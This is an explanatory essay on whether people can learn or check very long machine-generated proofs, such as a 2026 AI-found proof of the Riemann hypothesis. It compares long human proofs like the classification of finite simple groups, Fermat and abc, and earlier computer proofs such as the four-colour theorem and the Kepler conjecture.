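# Could mathematicians be taught machine-generated proofs that are too long for humans to check?

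## What does it take to check, understand or teach a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given other statements that people already accept. Until recently, one person wrote a proof and other people read it. Software can now find a proof, and different software can check it, without anyone following the argument. The most extreme case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026. It took up roughly 17 million lines of computer code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops the checking software declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later, though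 no human could digest a text of that length.

Whether people could still learn such a proof depends a good deal on what counts as learning one. Even the proof of a very small theorem can be learned in very different senses.

### One small theorem, proved three ways

Mathematicians start from axioms, which they accept without proof, and definitions, which fix the meaning of terms. A theorem is a statement proved from these. A lemma is an intermediate result that, once proved, can be used as a single step in longer proofs.

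The sum of the first n odd numbers is n² for every n. For example, 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. Here is the case n = 4 of this theorem as a picture.

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The square contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each odd number of digits wraps around two sides of the previous square to make the next one. Most people who look at this for a minute feel, correctly, that they see why the theorem is true. But the square has only sixteen digits, and the theorem is about every n. In *When will computers prove theorems?*, Kevin Buzzard (2020) describes a lesson in which he brings about 100 coloured plastic shapes to class and groups them by colour. The students see at once that the groups do not overlap, and he then has to explain that they have seen an example and still need a proof. The square of digits comes closer to a proof than the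 plastic shapes only because a viewer can see how to add the next layer, and the one after that.

The same theorem has a short proof by induction, a method that proves the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². Suppose that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, so the new total is k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)². The claim therefore holds for k + 1, and so for every n. This is an informal proof, meaning an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps to a trained reader. It covers all the cases that the picture only suggests. But a reader can agree with every word without noticing the growing square or learning how anyone guessed n².

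In a formal proof, every step is written in a fixed symbolic language and follows by a stated rule, so the reader has no gaps to fill in. Let S(n) be the sum of the first n odd numbers, with S(0) = 0 and S(k+1) = S(k) + (2k+1).

```
1.  S(0) = 0                       definition of S
2.  0 = 0·0                        multiplication by 0
3.  S(0) = 0·0                     from 1 and 2
4.  Suppose S(k) = k·k             assumption
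5.  S(k+1) = S(k) + (2k+1)         definition of S
6.  S(k+1) = k·k + (2k+1)          put 4 into 5
7.  k·k + (2k+1) = (k+1)·(k+1)     algebra
8.  S(k+1) = (k+1)·(k+1)           from 6 and 7
9.  S(n) = n·n for every n         induction, from 3 and 4–8
```

Even this proof skips steps. "Algebra" in line 7 combines several rules, and spelling it out from the basic laws of arithmetic takes about ten more lines. Buzzard estimates that the schoolbook expansion of (a + b)³ needs at least 30 lines at that level of detail, most of them rearrangements that a mathematician makes without comment.

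People write formal proofs in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. In Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the machine proofs of 2026, a small core called the kernel checks whether each step is valid. A proof that the kernel accepts is certified, whether or not any person has followed it. Formalisation means translating a statement or an informal proof into such a language.

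The nine lines show that nothing is missing apart from the algebra, but they give little sense of what matters. Lines 5 to 7 contain the whole idea and lines 1 to 3 are routine, yet they all look alike. Terence Tao raises a similar worry about machine-written prose in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Too much polish removes these signs, making the text hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

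### Being certain and knowing why

A reader of a proof may become certain that the statement is true, become certain that the argument proves it, or understand why the statement is true. Readers often have one of these without the others.

Someone who has checked the theorem by adding up odd numbers as far as a thousand will hardly doubt it, but hasn't proved it. Mathematicians were in much the same position with the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that they had widely assumed for decades that it was true, and hoped a proof would bring new ideas that would work elsewhere. Being certain that a statement is true is different from being certain that the argument for it is correct, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. A certified proof gives both kinds of certainty, as long as the formal statement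 matches what people meant by the informal one, but it may not help anyone understand why the statement is true.

Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) uses two proofs of the same theorem to show the difference between being certain it is true and explaining why. The theorem is that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and 5 × 13 = 65 = 7² + 4². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges it into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anybody who knows school algebra can check this proof, but it makes the result look like an accident. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each such number has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A sum of two squares is a norm, so the theorem follows in one line. Both proofs are correct, and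 the second takes more preparation, but Avigad says it is the one that gives even experts a warm feeling.

Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that a proof can be valuable as a source of knowledge without being formalisable, and that being formalisable is not enough to make it valuable in this way. A reader who doubts the first claim can still accept the second, which Avigad's example already makes plausible, since two proofs can be equally correct and differ in what they are good for.

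### Three levels of learning

A person can also learn a proof at different levels. They can follow every step, know the plan and the key ideas, or use those ideas on new problems.

Following every step is the easiest of these to test. An examiner can point to a line and ask what justifies it, or plant an error and see whether the reader finds it. For example, a reader who doesn't notice 2k − 1 written in place of 2k + 1 in the induction above has not followed the proof. The slip is natural, because 2k − 1 is the kth odd number and the argument needs the next one.

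A reader can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people, having checked each deduction, still want to know why the deductions come in this order and no other. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) defines understanding with this point in mind. It treats the plan of a proof as a tree. The root is the goal of proving the theorem, each goal branches into smaller goals, and the tips are single deductions. The paper's example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The plan is to treat even n and odd n separately and then combine the two cases. If n = 2k, the expression is 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it is 2(2k² + 5k + 2), so it is even in both cases. On this account, to understand the proof a reader must reconstruct the tree and be able to reproduce the reasoning that led from each goal to the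 smaller ones.

That standard is demanding, because the complete tree has a tip for every deduction and nobody could keep all of a very long proof in mind. For such a proof, knowing the plan must mean knowing the upper branches. Good evidence that someone knows it would be that they can explain the proof without the text, say what a given lemma is for, and rebuild a missing part from its place in the plan. Tao proposes a similar rule for publication: authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result should not publish it. A talk alone is weaker evidence than it used to be. Amir Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that a student can now get a complete solution with a fluent explanation in seconds, and hand in work that looks just like the work of someone who understands it. Answering questions from the audience would be better evidence,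 because they are harder to prepare for.

Avigad cares most about the level of using the ideas, since he thinks a theory of mathematical understanding should be a theory of abilities. The evidence for this level is success on a problem that the proof did not mention. For example, someone who has learned the odd-number theorem could be asked about the sums 1, 1 + 7, 1 + 7 + 19 and 1 + 7 + 19 + 37, which equal the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64. A person who understood the picture may see that each new number is a shell around three faces of a cube, just as each odd number was a layer around two sides of a square. A person who only checked the nine formal lines has much less to help them see this.

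### Thurston's view, and the replies to it

*On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the geometer William Thurston, makes the best-known case for putting understanding first. Thurston held that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that their work shouldn't be measured by counting theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and some people objected to the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result, and that they wanted to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

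His most interesting evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a conventional, forbidding style that assumed a background few readers had. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on explaining concepts and ways of thinking, sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs. That field thrived. Two cases reported by the man at the centre of both can't prove much about proofs in general, but they do suggest that a correct, published proof can fail to teach anybody anything.

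Thurston also found that the time needed to explain a proof depends on the audience. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of his argument to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. Within a single specialty, he estimated, a solution might take minutes to explain in conversation, an hour to present as a talk, and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages.

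Thurston's essay was never settled doctrine, though people now quote it as if it were. He wrote it to defend himself after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had written against speculative mathematics and used his work as an example (*Mathematical Illustration*, 2026). Jaffe and Quinn (1994) answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, object to drawing general conclusions from famous mathematicians' remarks, since surveys show that mathematicians' opinions about proof are diverse and unstable. These objections don't refute the weaker claim that many mathematicians want understanding as well as truth. Tao calls the work of providing that understanding "proof digestion".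 It includes exposition, refereeing, and the slow process of finding the right proof of a result and getting the result into textbooks.

### Relying on proofs one has not read

Mathematicians constantly use results that they have not checked. Buzzard explains that a doctoral student may assume any theorem that has appeared in a reasonably prestigious journal and that the student's supervisor believes. Buzzard's own thesis rested entirely on a theorem of Pierre Deligne whose proof he had not read in detail. At the time, the literature contained little more than a sketch of the proof, but this caused no trouble because the proof was "known to the experts".

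Such trust assumes that there are experts to ask. As a student, Thurston was suspicious of this arrangement until he found that when he asked about a doubtful point, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. He also found published theorems that everyone in the field knew to be false. The journals had not corrected them, so a newcomer who relied only on the printed record would have gone wrong. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, asks whether mathematical culture is an unavoidable part of accepting a proof, however hard people try to build foolproof systems.

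When a proof is certified but nobody has read it, software takes the place of the expert who would have checked it. This may be an improvement for someone who only wants to quote the theorem, and Thurston himself allowed that people sometimes want a result to rely on without wanting to learn it. But there is nobody to ask about the proof. Tao would call such a proof incomplete even after formal verification. That is a proposal about what mathematicians should value, and it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

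### Too long for whom?

A proof is surveyable when it is short and clear enough for one person to go through and take in as a whole. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko applied this idea to the four-colour proof in 1979, but Ludwig Wittgenstein had already claimed that a proof must be surveyable. Büttner (2017), in *Surveyability and mathematical certainty*, reads this as a condition for using the word "proof" at all, and objects that people do not use the word that way. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, describes a "mesoscopic" kind, between surveying a single step and surveying the whole proof, in which a person uses geometric intuition to grasp a group of elementary steps together. One layer of the odd-number square would be an example, since a single look at it replaces ten lines of algebra.

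"Too long to check" is vaguer still. It may mean too long for one person with other things to do, for anyone in a lifetime, or for a whole community sharing the work. If a reader needs a minute for each line and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, 17 million lines take about 140 years. A hundred readers who divided the text and trusted one another would need about a year and a half. Mathematicians have accepted that kind of division before, for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Moradifam says that no single mathematician is expected to hold it in mind, and *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) studies it as a case of knowledge that belongs to a group of people.

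A proof's length also depends on how it is written, and somebody may find a shorter version. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same results. At a minute a line, one person could read that in roughly eight months. The minute is only a guess, and compressed code may well take longer per line. Buzzard, for example, prints a one-line Lean proof that a beginner would find far harder than the five-line version of the same argument.

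All of these estimates are for following every step. An enormous proof can have a short plan, so a proof that nobody could check by hand might still contain something teachable. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, by 1 December 2026 the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had published a 15-step account of the basic argument for the Riemann hypothesis. Others had released full-length versions in ordinary mathematical language, 1,155 and 1,687 pages long, written largely with AI. No independent person had yet reviewed either in full.

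## How long are the longest human proofs, and how do people learn them?

As a rule of thumb, a proof was unusually long at 100 pages in 1900, about 200 in 1950, and about 500 in 2000. A few proofs are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups is the longest, excluding proofs that rely on huge computer calculations, such as that of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. Most estimates of its length range from 10,000 to 20,000 pages. Nobody can give an exact figure because the proof is scattered across several hundred journal articles, most published between 1955 and 2004, by about 100 authors.

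### What the classification says, and how its proof goes

A group is a collection of moves, such as the rotations of a shape. Doing two of the moves in a row gives a move in the collection, and the collection includes a move that undoes each one. The six rotations of a regular hexagon form a group. The hexagon's corners make up two triangles, and each rotation either keeps the triangles in place or swaps them. So the group of six can be broken into a group of two (keep or swap) and a group of three (the turns of one triangle), much as 6 factors into 2 × 3. A simple group can't be broken into smaller groups this way. The five rotations of a regular pentagon form a simple group, and so do the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, the solid with 20 triangular faces.

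The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, which mathematicians call sporadic. One family consists of the rotations of polygons with a prime number of sides. Another, the alternating groups, consists of the ways to reshuffle five or more objects by an even number of swaps. The other 16 families, the groups of Lie type, come roughly from grids of numbers in finite number systems. The largest exception, the monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and the original proofs that it exists and is unique took about 200 pages.

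The statement fits in a paragraph, and so does a good part of the plan. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be the smallest simple group missing from it. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved a theorem in 1963, in 255 pages, which implies that G has an even number of elements. It follows that G contains an involution, a move that undoes itself. Some elements of G give the same result whether one does them before or after the involution. They form a smaller group, and the building blocks of that smaller group must already be on the list. Richard Brauer had suggested working back from the smaller group to G. So group theorists went through the possible smaller groups and showed, case by case, that G was on the list after all, which is a contradiction. (A large class of groups needs other tools, but the idea of taking a smallest missing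 group stays the same.)

A newcomer can quickly learn some of the ideas behind the classification of the finite simple groups. Testa's (2026) 22-slide lecture, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, goes straight from the definition of a group to involutions. The proof is long because it has many cases. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for finishing it, and different people took on different steps.

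Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, and in 1985 Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* gave its length as 15,000 pages. But one case was missing. Gorenstein had been misinformed about the quasithin groups, roughly those that resemble small matrix groups over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, and nobody had finished that case. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did so in 2004, in two books totaling about 1,300 pages.

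For about twenty years, mathematicians used a theorem whose proof lacked a piece longer than most books. The theorem turned out to be true, so what they had built on it was safe. But the episode shows that a large community of experts can be wrong about the state of its own proof. Each specialist could vouch for a part, but people wrongly believed that someone else had finished the missing one. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker study the classification as a project that spanned countries and generations, and ask what roles trust and consensus played.

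### Who knows the proof now?

Nobody is tested on the whole classification, so any count of the people who know it is a guess. The most likely candidates are Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who wrote a 350-page outline of the proof that completes two earlier volumes by Gorenstein. In 2015, Scientific American compared their book to student crib notes for the full proof. The original runs to 10,000 to 15,000 pages, so the outline has about one page for every 30 or 40 of the original. A reader who masters it and Gorenstein's volumes knows the plan in great detail but would still have to take most of the individual arguments on trust.

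Gorenstein died in 1992. Aschbacher was born in 1944, Lyons in 1945 and Solomon in 1948, so the people who can say from memory why a particular lemma is there are mostly near or past eighty. Specialists have responded by rewriting the proof. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon published the first volume of this "second-generation" proof in 1994, and ten volumes were out by 2023, the last two with Inna Capdeboscq as a co-author. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) called the task Herculean. In 2012 Solomon thought it would take another five volumes. Four have appeared since then, several more are in preparation, and the new proof has already reached the 5,000 pages that the team once expected for the whole.

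Rewriting the proof is easier than the original work partly because the full list of sporadic groups is now known. The mathematicians who first worked on it didn't know how many there were, and they discovered some while proving something else. They used more general methods than they needed, and different papers identified the same groups several times. Anyone who starts from the final list can avoid this. The new proof is shorter overall, but it is harder to read one part at a time. Many of the old papers proved a self-contained theorem about a special case, which a person could read on its own. The new version postpones many special cases until it has stronger assumptions to work with, so those theorems no longer have short proofs of their own.

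Some younger group theorists are looking for a new proof of part of the classification, not only learning the old one. Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications* (2025) describes a March 2025 workshop that examined a programme to do this with fusion systems, a theory that began in other fields. Capdeboscq was one of the three organisers. By late October 2026, the company Axiom Math had also reported a formalisation of the theorem. A certified proof would protect against another gap like the one in the quasithin case, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who can explain it.

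### Fermat and Poincaré

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Its proof is 129 pages long but has a short plan. If there were a solution, one could use it to build a certain curve. Kenneth Ribet had shown that this curve could not be "modular", which means having a kind of hidden symmetry. Andrew Wiles showed that every curve in a class containing this one is modular, so there is no solution.

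Wiles first explained the central calculation to Nicholas Katz, a Princeton colleague, in 1993 by presenting it as a graduate course. The students didn't know what the calculation was for, and they dropped out one by one until only Katz was left. Katz knew the goal, but he also had decades of background, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the plan. It does show that a correct sequence of steps offers little to people who don't know its purpose.

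Six referees then divided up a manuscript of about 200 pages. Katz spent July and August of 1993 on his part and sent Wiles questions almost daily. One of them exposed a gap, which Wiles repaired about a year later with Richard Taylor, and the finished proof came out in 1995. That summer a ten-day conference in Boston taught the whole argument to other number theorists, and Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor wrote a long exposition. People still teach the proof, and in 2026 Kevin Buzzard gave British doctoral students 11 lectures on a more modern version.

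Wiles's 129 pages leave out most of the mathematics that his proof relies on. In September 2026 Anthropic's software agents produced a Lean version of 13 million lines, which TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* compares with the 129 pages. That is about 100,000 lines for each page. Buzzard reckoned in 2020 that formalising a paper makes it around four times longer. At 50 lines a page, that would bring Wiles's proof to about 26,000 lines, so almost all of the 13 million must be something else. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives the main reason, which is that human proofs build on centuries of published work, very little of which had been formalised. Some of the extra length is presumably long-winded code. A number theorist who reads Wiles has been studying the published background since their first degree.

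Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was hard to check because it was so brief. The conjecture says, roughly, that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman posted three papers online in 2002 and 2003, about 70 pages in all, which left out so much that experts could not tell at first whether the argument was complete. He gave lectures and answered questions in the United States in the spring of 2003, then left others to work out the details. Three pairs of mathematicians did so, and by 2006 they had produced versions several hundred pages long.

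Here the longer text was easier to learn from than the shorter one. A specialist who already knew the techniques might prefer Perelman's 70 pages, but there were hardly any such specialists. So page count is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to learn unless we also know how much each page leaves the reader to work out.

### Geometric Langlands and abc

The geometric Langlands conjecture proposes a correspondence between two different kinds of object that mathematicians attach to a curved surface. People often compare it to breaking a sound into pure notes. In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues posted a proof in five papers totaling more than 800 pages. The proof relies on geometry that Gaitsgory and Nick Rozenblyum had already set out in a two-volume book of about the same length.

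Gaitsgory had worked on the problem for about three decades and published an outline of a proof for one important case in 2013, so people in the field could learn the plan, argue about it and get used to the language long before they had the complete proof. He received the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics for this work in April 2025, less than a year after the first papers appeared, and no public dispute about the proof's correctness has followed. That is quick acceptance for an 800-page proof, but most mathematicians who accept the result are relying on the people likeliest to have read it, who are the nine authors and a few dozen others who already worked with the same tools.

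Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture went very differently. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. In 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is smaller than 32. Such cases are uncommon. The conjecture says that for any power above 1, even 1.01, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

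In August 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers, totalling about 500 pages, that drew on many more pages of his earlier work. He did not go abroad to lecture on them. Most participants in workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 still could not follow the central argument afterwards. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading specialists in neighbouring fields, spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that a step in the third paper, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating certain objects as identical when he needs to keep them apart.

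The two sides still disagree. A journal published by Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto printed the papers in 2021, after he had recused himself from the editorial decision. A small group of mathematicians accepts the proof and has published work that builds on it, but most other number theorists regard abc as unproved. In 2024 Kirti Joshi claimed to have repaired the argument by a different route, and both Scholze and Mochizuki rejected his claim. Mochizuki has more recently spoken in favour of translating the theory into Lean.

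The usual tests of understanding failed in the case of Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. His supporters can explain the theory, say what its parts are for and use it in new papers, so by the standards that work for other proofs, they have learned it. Their critics say there is no valid proof to learn. A reader who gets stuck at Corollary 3.12 can't tell whether the text is wrong or they have misunderstood it, and most people will not spend years finding out.

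Readers of a machine-checked proof would not have this problem. If the formal statement is the right one, readers who get stuck on a step know that it holds and that more effort could help them understand it.

The table summarizes the four cases. The last column is a rough judgement based on who has taught or written about each proof, because nobody records who has read them.

| Proof | Length | Time to verify | People who have mastered it |
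|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | 129 pages | About two years, including the repair | Probably hundreds |
| Poincaré | About 70 pages, expanded to several hundred | Three to four years | Six authors of detailed versions at first, now perhaps hundreds |
| Geometric Langlands | More than 800 pages | About a year to wide acceptance | Perhaps a few dozen |
| abc (claimed) | About 500 pages | No agreement after 14 years | Disputed |

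Length predicts very little about how quickly mathematicians accepted these four proofs. The longest won acceptance fastest, while Perelman's 70 pages took experts more than three years. Two other things seem to matter more: how many people already knew the proof's language and plan when it appeared, and whether its authors were willing to explain it in terms others could use. Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Perelman, for example, explained his work in person, but only for a while.

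### What a reader needs before page one

Training for this kind of reading takes most of a decade. A first degree lasts three or four years. Buzzard says its early courses stay close to the axioms, so students could in principle trace every proof back to them. In later courses they no longer can. A lecturer may prove something by drawing a picture, or call a step obvious, and students have to develop a sense of which gaps they could fill. Those who manage it go on to a doctorate, which takes another three to six years.

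A doctoral student then learns a subject in a different way. Buzzard borrows a term from programming and says that the student knows the "interface" to the objects of the field, meaning the theorems about them and how to use those theorems, without necessarily knowing the proofs. This is efficient, and nobody would reach the front of a field without it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the resulting reliance on other people's checking a "trust bottleneck".

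After the doctorate, mathematicians study long proofs in specialist seminars. A group divides a long paper among its members, and each member prepares one part and presents it to the rest, who interrupt with questions. Everyone hears the whole proof explained and works through one part in detail. If nobody in the group understands a step, one of them writes to the author. Most readers of a long proof have therefore followed every step in some parts, know the plan in others, and rely on a colleague for the rest.

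All this works only where there are enough people. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* points out that some research areas have fewer than a dozen members, and that specialists often struggle to understand even the abstracts of papers from another field. When Scholze wanted a difficult argument of his checked in 2020, nobody else knew the area well enough. He turned to people who work with proof assistants, and about half a year later they had confirmed the part he was worried about. Several of them had to learn a good deal of his mathematics to do this, so the formalisation also trained some new readers.

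### How many years of reading?

The rough reading times in the table below are based on Thurston's estimate that a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes hours or days to read. The fast rate assumes that "hours" means four hours for 20 pages, or 40 pages in an eight-hour day. The slow rate assumes that "days" means three days for 15 pages, or five pages a day.

Katz's summer of refereeing gives a third reading rate. If the six referees had equal shares of the 200 pages, he read about 33 pages in some 43 working days, or a little under one page a day. The table rounds this up to one. A working year here is 250 days.

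| Length | Fast: 40 pages a day | Slow: 5 pages a day | Refereeing: 1 page a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pages | 1 week | 8 weeks | 10 months |
| 1,000 pages | 5 weeks | 10 months | 4 years |
| 10,000 pages | 1 year | 8 years | 40 years |

All the figures assume that the reader has finished the training, has no teaching or research duties, keeps the same pace throughout and still remembers the beginning at the end. The last two assumptions are especially generous for 10,000 pages. The calculation also treats all pages as alike, which Perelman's papers show to be wrong. The equal split of pages among the referees is also a guess. If Katz had twice as many pages as the average referee, his rate doubles and the estimate falls from 40 years to 20.

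Even so, the differences are large enough to be useful. A specialist can learn a 200-page proof alongside an ordinary job. A 1,000-page proof takes about as long as part of a doctorate at the slow rate and a whole doctorate at the refereeing rate. At 10,000 pages, a careful check by one person would take an entire career, so it's unsurprising that the classification has been a group effort from the start. The fast column is more realistic than it looks, because someone reading a settled proof to learn it can skim where a referee has to stop. But after a year of skimming, that person would know the plan and many of the ideas without having checked the proof.

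### From 500 pages to six

All of these estimates assume that the length of a proof is fixed, but sometimes a much shorter proof is found. Students learn a formula for solving equations whose highest power is x², and longer formulas exist for x³ and x⁴. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published an argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists for x⁵. His argument was about 500 pages long and had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824.

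The ratio of more than 80 to one slightly overstates how much the proof shrank. Abel was paying the printer himself, so he compressed his argument, and his fuller version of 1826 took about 20 pages. Most students now learn the theorem in a course on Galois theory, which Évariste Galois began a few years after Abel. By the end of the course, the result follows from the fact that the 60 ways to reshuffle five objects by an even number of swaps form a simple group (the icosahedron's group again). The course may well fill 100 or 200 pages of a textbook, but those pages also answer many other questions, so students have reasons to read them besides this theorem.

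Other proofs have shrunk in similar ways. In 1905, Emanuel Lasker needed 98 pages to prove a theorem in algebra that now takes less than one page. The proof became shorter mainly because Emmy Noether found the right general condition to assume, which made most of his calculations unnecessary. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof that the sharp points of certain geometric shapes can be smoothed out was 216 pages long, and later versions are 10 or 20.

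Mathematicians may never find such an idea for a given proof, and logicians know of theorems that have no short proof within a given system. Some of the best simplifiers in the subject have worked on the classification of finite simple groups for more than thirty years, and its proof is still thousands of pages long. Gorenstein suggested that it might stay that long because the list of groups is itself complicated, with 26 exceptions that any proof must cover, and because nobody has yet found a single description of the simple groups from which the whole list would follow.

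## Did people ever learn the earlier computer proofs?

Mathematicians have fifty years of experience with proofs that rely on computers, and how much they learned from a proof has depended more on why it was hard to read than on its size. In some, people worked out a plan and a computer went through more cases than anyone could manage by hand. In others, a computer searched an enormous number of possibilities and recorded the search. A few machine proofs fit on a page and are still hard to follow.

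### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof builds on an older argument that takes a few minutes to learn. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Every smaller map needs at most four. If a country on this map had three neighbours or fewer, you could shrink it to nothing, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour none of its neighbours has. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five, so the map has no such country.

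Now suppose that a country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. From the red neighbour, you visit every country you can reach by crossing only red and green countries. If you never reach the green neighbour, you can swap red and green in every country you visited. This turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the middle country. If you do reach the green neighbour, your path and the middle country form a ring that separates blue from yellow. You can then swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the ring, which frees blue.

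Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so only the case of five remained. Alfred Kempe thought he had dealt with it in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument in 1890. Appel and Haken replaced the single country with clusters of countries, called configurations. They needed a list of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them but the smallest bad map can't contain any, which would show that there is no bad map.

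They used a method called discharging to show that every map contains a configuration from the list. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between nearby countries without changing the total, so some country must still end up with a positive charge. The last step is to show that a country can end up with a positive charge only near a configuration on the list.

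Appel and Haken's list had nearly 1,500 configurations, and a computer checked that none could occur in the smallest bad map. According to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, also checked a good deal by hand. Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could have printed the full proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) quotes this remark and argues that humans devised the strategy and that the machine's work was tedious, not deep.

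Later authors simplified the proof but still used a computer. A 1997 version by Robertson, Sanders and colleagues needs 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. Their paper *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) explains that they verified two lemmas by computer instead of giving a written proof. Newcomers can learn the plan of the 1997 version from *An Introduction to the Discharging Method* (2017). Georges Gonthier formalised the theorem in 2005 using Coq, another proof assistant, which settled most remaining doubts about whether it was true.

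Since then the lists have become longer. *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) uses 2,822 configurations, because it accepts only those that colour swaps alone can handle. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use more than 8,200, and no person needs to look at any of them. This longer list lets them prove the stronger result that a large map can be simplified in many separate places, not just one, which gives a much faster way to colour it. They leave a case analysis to the computer when the program is easier to understand than the analysis would be by hand.

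Specialists know the plan of the four-colour proof and can use its ideas to prove new theorems, although nobody has followed every step. But Inoue and colleagues note that every correct proof so far relies on a computer. In half a century, nobody has explained why four colours are enough without using a long list of cases.

### Kepler's cannonballs

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They divided space into cells so that any counterexample would have to show up in the immediate surroundings of one ball, and represented the arrangement of neighbouring balls as a network of points and lines. One program lists every network that a counterexample could have, a second rules them out one at a time, and a third proves about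 a thousand inequalities that the argument needs.

Twelve referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture until they became exhausted and quit, Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, they had told the journal that they were 99% certain it was correct. The proof did not appear in full until 2006. Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, reported that every detail the referees checked turned out to be essentially correct, and that they became strongly convinced the approach worked. They had evidently learned a lot of the proof, but they could not vouch for all of it.

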